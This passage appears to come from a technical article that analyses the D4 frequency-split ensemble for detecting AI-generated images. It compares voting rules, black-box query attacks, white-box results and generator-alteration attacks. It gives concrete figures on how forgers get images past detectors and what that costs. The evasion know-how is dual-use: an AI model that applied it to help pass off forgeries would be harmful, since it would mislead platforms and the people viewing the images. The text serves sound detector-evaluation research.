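| Four (at-least-one voting) | 1.00 | 9 |

The lemma's upper limit also applies only if every direction fools the same members, but an attacker doesn't care which members a perturbation fools. If fooling two is enough, there are 18 directions against the first two members and another 18 against the other two. They are all at right angles because they use different frequencies, so there are at least 36 in total, as many as for a single member. If the attacker has to fool three, perturbations that raise three losses and lower the fourth also bring the total back to 36. So under majority voting the number of directions may not fall, even though the smallest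 successful perturbation is 73% longer.

### What each voting rule costs in false alarms

Under at-least-one voting, an attacker must fool every member, but one mistaken member is enough to flag a real photo. If each of four members wrongly flags 2% of real images and their errors are independent, the ensemble flags 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%. On the earlier platform with 990,000 real photos, that would be about 77,000 false alarms, compared with about 20,000 for a single member. Under the majority rule, at least two members must be wrong about the same photo, which would happen only 0.23% of the time.

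The four networks' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the networks examine the same photo and were trained on the same data. A heavily compressed photo could mislead all four. If their errors always coincided, the ensemble would flag 2% of real images under either rule.

To compare the rules fairly, we can set the thresholds so that every rule has the same overall false-alarm rate. In the worked example, suppose the members' scores for real images are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the forgery's score starts 1.0 above each member's original threshold. The table includes a detector that adds the four scores instead of taking a vote.

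| Decision rule | False alarms with each member at 2% | Smallest successful perturbation | Smallest perturbation with 2% false alarms overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At least one of four | 7.8% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Majority of four (three to fool) | 0.23% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Sum of four scores | 0.002% | 1.00 | 1.21 |

At the same false-alarm rate, majority voting is slightly better than at-least-one voting, and adding the scores is better than both. Adding does well because it uses each member's confidence, which voting discards. The exact figures depend on the assumed spread of scores, and real networks may behave differently. Hooda and colleagues report only average precision on unperturbed images, so readers can't tell from it how many real photos D4 would flag at the setting they attacked.

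## How the split-spectrum detector performed under attack

The gradients of D4's members are at right angles regardless of how well the detector works, so the case for D4 depends on experiments. In the published experiments, Hooda and colleagues gave the attacker only the detector's decision on each submitted image, without weights or scores, and a decoy can't divert attacks of this kind.

### Six query attacks on bedroom pictures

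The main test used pictures of bedrooms generated by LDM, a diffusion model. Hooda and colleagues compared D4 with four detectors they trained themselves. Three were the ensembles described earlier: EnsembleDet, Khan's, and Devasthale and Sural's, whose members had adversarial training on forged images. The fourth was an undivided detector, a single network that received the whole spectrum and had the same adversarial training as D4's members.

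Each attack tried to get 100 forgeries past each detector, with up to 50,000 queries and an l2 limit of 10. Hooda and colleagues estimate that this many queries would cost $50 to $75 on a commercial platform. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a perturbation of norm 10 can change every value in the image by 6.6 brightness levels. That is a generous limit, a hundred times the norm Carlini and Farid needed against Wang's detector, although they had its weights.

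The table gives the AP on unattacked images and the ASR of each attack, in per cent.

| Detector | AP | SurFree | HSJA | QEBA | Triangle | Boundary | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Khan's ensemble | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 100 |
| Devasthale and Sural's ensemble | 100 | 91 | 23 | 97 | 18 | 19 | 43 |
| Undivided detector | 98 | 93 | 11 | 53 | 51 | 6 | 10 |
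| D4 | 93 | 28 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

SurFree, which searches in random directions without estimating a gradient, was the most successful attack on D4, but it got only 28 of 100 forgeries past the detector, even after 50,000 queries. Against the other four detectors, it succeeded with 91 to 100 forgeries, and its success rate typically passed 80% within 20,000 queries.

With only 100 images, D4's 28% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 20% and 37%, and the undivided detector's 93% with a true rate between about 86% and 97%. These ranges are far apart, so chance can't explain the difference. Chance could explain the small gaps under Boundary, where D4 did slightly worse than the undivided detector (8% compared with 6%), and under SignOPT, where D4 did slightly better.

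The low figures for the other five attacks are weaker evidence than they seem. SurFree got 93 forgeries past the undivided detector, while Boundary got only six past it. If both attacks used the same images, Boundary missed working perturbations for at least 87 of them, and it may have missed many on D4 as well. All six attacks ran with their default settings.

An attacker can also try several attacks on the same forgery. The paper doesn't report what share of the forgeries got past D4 under at least one of the six attacks, but the separate rates show that it was at least 28% and at most 49%, the sum of all six.

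A forger who will accept any convincing bedroom image needs 3.6 attempts on average at an ASR of 28%. At $50 to $75 per attempt, one successful forgery costs about $180 to $270, compared with $54 to $81 against the undivided detector. D4 therefore roughly triples the cost, though a platform that limits submissions would make either attack much harder.

Two gaps in the comparison could make D4 look more robust than it is. D4 has four networks and the undivided detector has one, but the comparison did not include four networks that each receive the whole spectrum and have the same adversarial training. The false-alarm rates are also missing, and a detector that flags more images of every kind is harder to get past.

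### Other generators and other subjects

Hooda and colleagues repeated the six attacks on bedroom images from two more diffusion models, DDIM and PNDM, after training the detectors on images from each. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Generator | Detector | SurFree | HSJA | QEBA | Triangle | Boundary | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | Undivided | 95 | 18 | 99 | 4 | 26 | 24 |
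| DDIM | D4 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| PNDM | Undivided | 100 | 87 | 77 | 16 | 91 | 89 |
| PNDM | D4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D4 did much better than the undivided detector against the strongest attacks and about the same against some weak ones, such as Triangle on DDIM images. The zeros for PNDM are notable because the undivided detector was most vulnerable there. An attack that fails in all 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%, and the six zeros can't be treated as 600 independent attempts if the attacks used the same images.

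The next test used SurFree alone to attack the detectors trained on bedrooms, this time on images of faces. D4's ASR was 28% for LDM, 15% for DDIM and 0% for PNDM, compared with 95% to 100% for the undivided detector. But D4 was less accurate on unattacked faces from DDIM, with an AP of 78% compared with the undivided detector's 98%. Its AP was five percentage points lower on LDM faces and no lower on PNDM faces.

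D4 did worse on images from generators absent from its training data. In this test, D4 had trained only on LDM bedrooms, and Wang's detector only on images from ProGAN, an older type of generator called a generative adversarial network (GAN). The combination flags an image if either detector does. Each cell gives the AP, followed by the ASR where the paper reports one.

| Forgeries from | Wang's detector | D4 | Combination |
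|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 62 / – | 93 / 28 | 93 / 28 |
| DDIM | 68 / 100 | 70 / 9 | 70 / 9 |
| PNDM | 64 / 100 | 79 / 19 | 79 / 19 |
| StyleGAN | 95 / 100 | 67 / 14 | 80 / 54 |
| ProGAN | 100 / 100 | 59 / 28 | 100 / 63 |
| Diff-StyleGAN2 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 11 | 94 / 67 |

With equal numbers of real and forged images, guessing gives an AP of about 50%, so D4 is not much use on GAN images. Its ASR on them still looks good, at 11% to 28%, and the last column suggests why. The combination accepts an image only if D4 also accepts it, so it shouldn't be easier to fool than D4 alone. But the combination's ASR on StyleGAN images is 54%, compared with 14% for D4.

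The likeliest explanation is that the ASR counts only forgeries that the detector caught before the attack. The StyleGAN images that D4 misses then drop out of its own ASR. Wang's detector catches them, so they do count for the combination, and the attack always fools Wang's detector. If m is the share of forgeries that D4 misses without any attack, then

m + 0.14 × (1 − m) = 0.54,

which gives m ≈ 0.47. The same calculation gives 49% for ProGAN and 63% for Diff-StyleGAN2. On this reading, about half or more of the GAN forgeries get past D4 unaltered, and the low ASR describes only the rest.

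Hooda and colleagues present the combination of D4 and Wang's detector as a way to get the benefits of both. It catches far more GAN images than D4 and resists attack better than Wang's detector. But its AP on StyleGAN images is 15 percentage points below that of Wang's detector, and on diffusion images it does no better than D4.

### Noise, compression and an attack on spectral peaks

Images lose detail when people resize, compress or repost them. D4's AP on LDM bedrooms was 93% after blurring, but fell to 83% with JPEG compression at quality 80 and to 78% with random noise of standard deviation 2. If that 2 means brightness levels, the noise has an l2 norm of about 3, less than a third of the attackers' limit. Athalye and colleagues' warning signs include random noise that succeeds where an attack fails. Counting how many noisy forgeries D4 classifies as real would be a quick check for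 this, but the D4 paper reports only the AP.

Hooda and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive attack, which someone else had designed against frequency-based detectors. The attacker averages the spectra of many forged images and of many real ones, takes the difference as the generator's fingerprint, and subtracts a strengthened version of it from each forgery. D4's AP fell only from 93% to 92%. They suggest that D4 withstands the attack because its members have to use many frequencies besides the peaks.

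This attack is only weakly adaptive. The attacker knows that the detector analyses frequencies, but doesn't use the division of those frequencies into four shares, the members' gradients or the detector's decisions. Someone who knew the published design could train a substitute with four members, divide the frequencies among them by the same saliency method, and perturb forgeries until all four classify them as real. The published experiments on D4 include no transfer attack of this kind.

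### Identical members did better than mixed ones

D4 gets its variety from the frequencies instead of from different architectures, and Hooda and colleagues tested whether mixing architectures would help as well:

- Four VGG16 networks had an ASR of 35% and an AP of 91%.
- Three ResNet-50 networks had an ASR of 33%.
- One ResNet-50, one VGG16 and one InceptionV3 had an ASR of 99%.

The first two results are within sampling error of the standard version's 28%, so they don't show that the fourth member or the choice of ResNet-50 matters. The third is a complete failure, even though the mixed members still share no frequencies and their gradients are still at right angles. Having gradients at right angles therefore can't by itself explain D4's robustness.

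Hooda and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They computed the saliencies on a ResNet-50, and the resulting division may not suit other networks. Their theory also predicts the greatest benefit when the members are nearly identical. Both reasons are plausible, but neither fully explains why a mixed ensemble was no more robust than the undivided detector, at 93%. An operator who wanted to upgrade one member at a time would need that explanation.

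### The white-box results in an earlier version

The published paper leaves white-box attacks to future work. Hooda and colleagues call defending against them an open problem for all vision tasks, and point out that companies such as Intel and Reality Defender offer detection services with hidden internals. Abdullah's group takes a similar view of what is practical.

In a second version of the 2022 paper, Hooda and colleagues did claim white-box robustness. They tested smaller detectors, made up of four-layer networks, on 128-by-128-pixel faces from StyleGAN. The detectors averaged their members' outputs instead of using either of the voting rules in the theory. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard collection of three white-box attacks and one query attack. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly under one of the white-box attacks, at a limit of 8/255,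 as the number of steps grew.

| Detector | 50 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided, with adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two members, random division | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Two members, division by saliency | 100 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Four members, random division | 100 | 49 | 8 |
| Four members, division by saliency | 100 | 92 | 61 |

Dividing the frequencies clearly made the detector harder to attack, and dividing them by saliency worked better than dividing them at random. Three other ensembles, trained so that their members would have different weaknesses, all ended at 0%. With the attack held to a much smaller limit, an l2 norm of 1, the four-member detector still classified every image correctly after 1,000 steps, while the undivided one classified none correctly.

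The 61% is an upper bound on the detector's robustness, because errors rose from 8% to 39% between 500 and 1,000 steps and the test stopped there. The 50-step results are even less reliable as a measure of robustness. The 50-step attack never fooled the four-member detector at 16/255, but the 1,000-step attack fooled it on 39% of images at 8/255.

Results for other generators varied widely. On faces from StarGAN, a 50-step attack left 99.6% of images correctly classified at 4/255 but only 0.1% at 8/255. On images from BigGAN, the figure fell from 78.3% at 8/255 to 26.6% at 16/255. The split also reduced accuracy on unattacked video frames from FaceForensics++, from 98.8% to 90.6% for one type of manipulation and from 94.6% to 80.8% for another.

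### A warning sign in the transfer test

Hooda and colleagues argue that their detector doesn't mask gradients, because the DCT is a matrix multiplication that gradients can pass through. This is true of the DCT, but masking can also arise in training, as it did in the ballot classifiers. They therefore checked for Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs of masking and reported finding none, including no case of a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one.

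Their own transfer test seems to contradict this. They computed perturbations on an undivided detector and tried them on the four-member one. None worked at limits up to 16/255. At 32/255, the four-member detector classified only 49.1% of images correctly, although the paper reports at least 99.5% under direct white-box attack at the same limit. At an l2 limit of 20, it classified 1.4% correctly under the transferred perturbations and 98.5% under FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary.

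The direct attacks therefore failed to find perturbations that existed. This doesn't prove that the gradients were masked, since the attacks may only have needed more steps or better settings. The perturbations are also large, as an l2 norm of 20 on these small images means a typical change of 23 brightness levels, enough to hide many faint traces. Whether or not the gradients were masked, the figures near 100% can't be taken as measures of the detector's robustness.

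In the same version, Hooda and colleagues attacked D4's members one at a time and found that networks with half or a quarter of the frequencies were each more robust than the undivided network. So part of D4's advantage appears before the members combine their outputs. This fits the idea that a network with the full spectrum comes to depend on a few fragile frequencies. With an eighth of the spectrum, the results became erratic, and smaller shares brought no further improvement.

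### What changed before publication

Between that version and the published one, the forgeries changed from GAN images to diffusion images, the members from four-layer networks to ResNet-50s, and the adversarial training from 10-step to 50-step attacks. The published version has no white-box tests, and the improvement claimed in the abstract is now specifically in robustness to black-box attacks. Because of these changes, the old white-box figures don't apply directly to the published detector, and measuring its white-box robustness on diffusion images would require a new test.

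Accuracy on unattacked images also looks worse. The earlier detector had an AUC of 99.95% on StyleGAN faces, barely below the undivided detector's 99.99%. D4's AP on LDM bedrooms is 93%, compared with 98% for the undivided detector. The measures differ, but the frequency traces seem less redundant in diffusion images. About 3% of the frequencies were enough for nearly perfect detection of StyleGAN faces, while 6% gave only moderately good detection of diffusion images.

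### Forgeries that evade detection without added noise

All of these attacks add a small perturbation to a finished forgery. In Abdullah and colleagues' noise-free attacks, the attacker instead alters the generator and needs no access to the detector, not even to query it.

Abdullah and colleagues tested eight detectors, not including D4. One was a simple classifier that uses DCT frequencies. On images from 16 user-customised versions of Stable Diffusion, it lost 19.7% of its recall on average, the smallest loss of the seven detectors tested on these images (the eighth works only on faces). The worst detector lost 53.9%. The researchers attribute the classifier's smaller loss to frequency traces that the customised versions share with the images it was trained on. But frequency-based detectors were also among the most vulnerable to the altered generator.

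D4's members are larger networks with adversarial training, so they might do better than a simple classifier. But their training and D4's theory both deal with perturbations under a size limit, which a change of content can easily exceed. Suppose the lips in a 224 by 224 portrait cover 1,500 pixels, and lipstick changes two of the three colour values in each pixel by 0.3. The l2 norm of the change is √(1,500 × 2 × 0.3²) ≈ 16, well over the limit of 10 in D4's tests, yet nobody would find the portrait suspicious.
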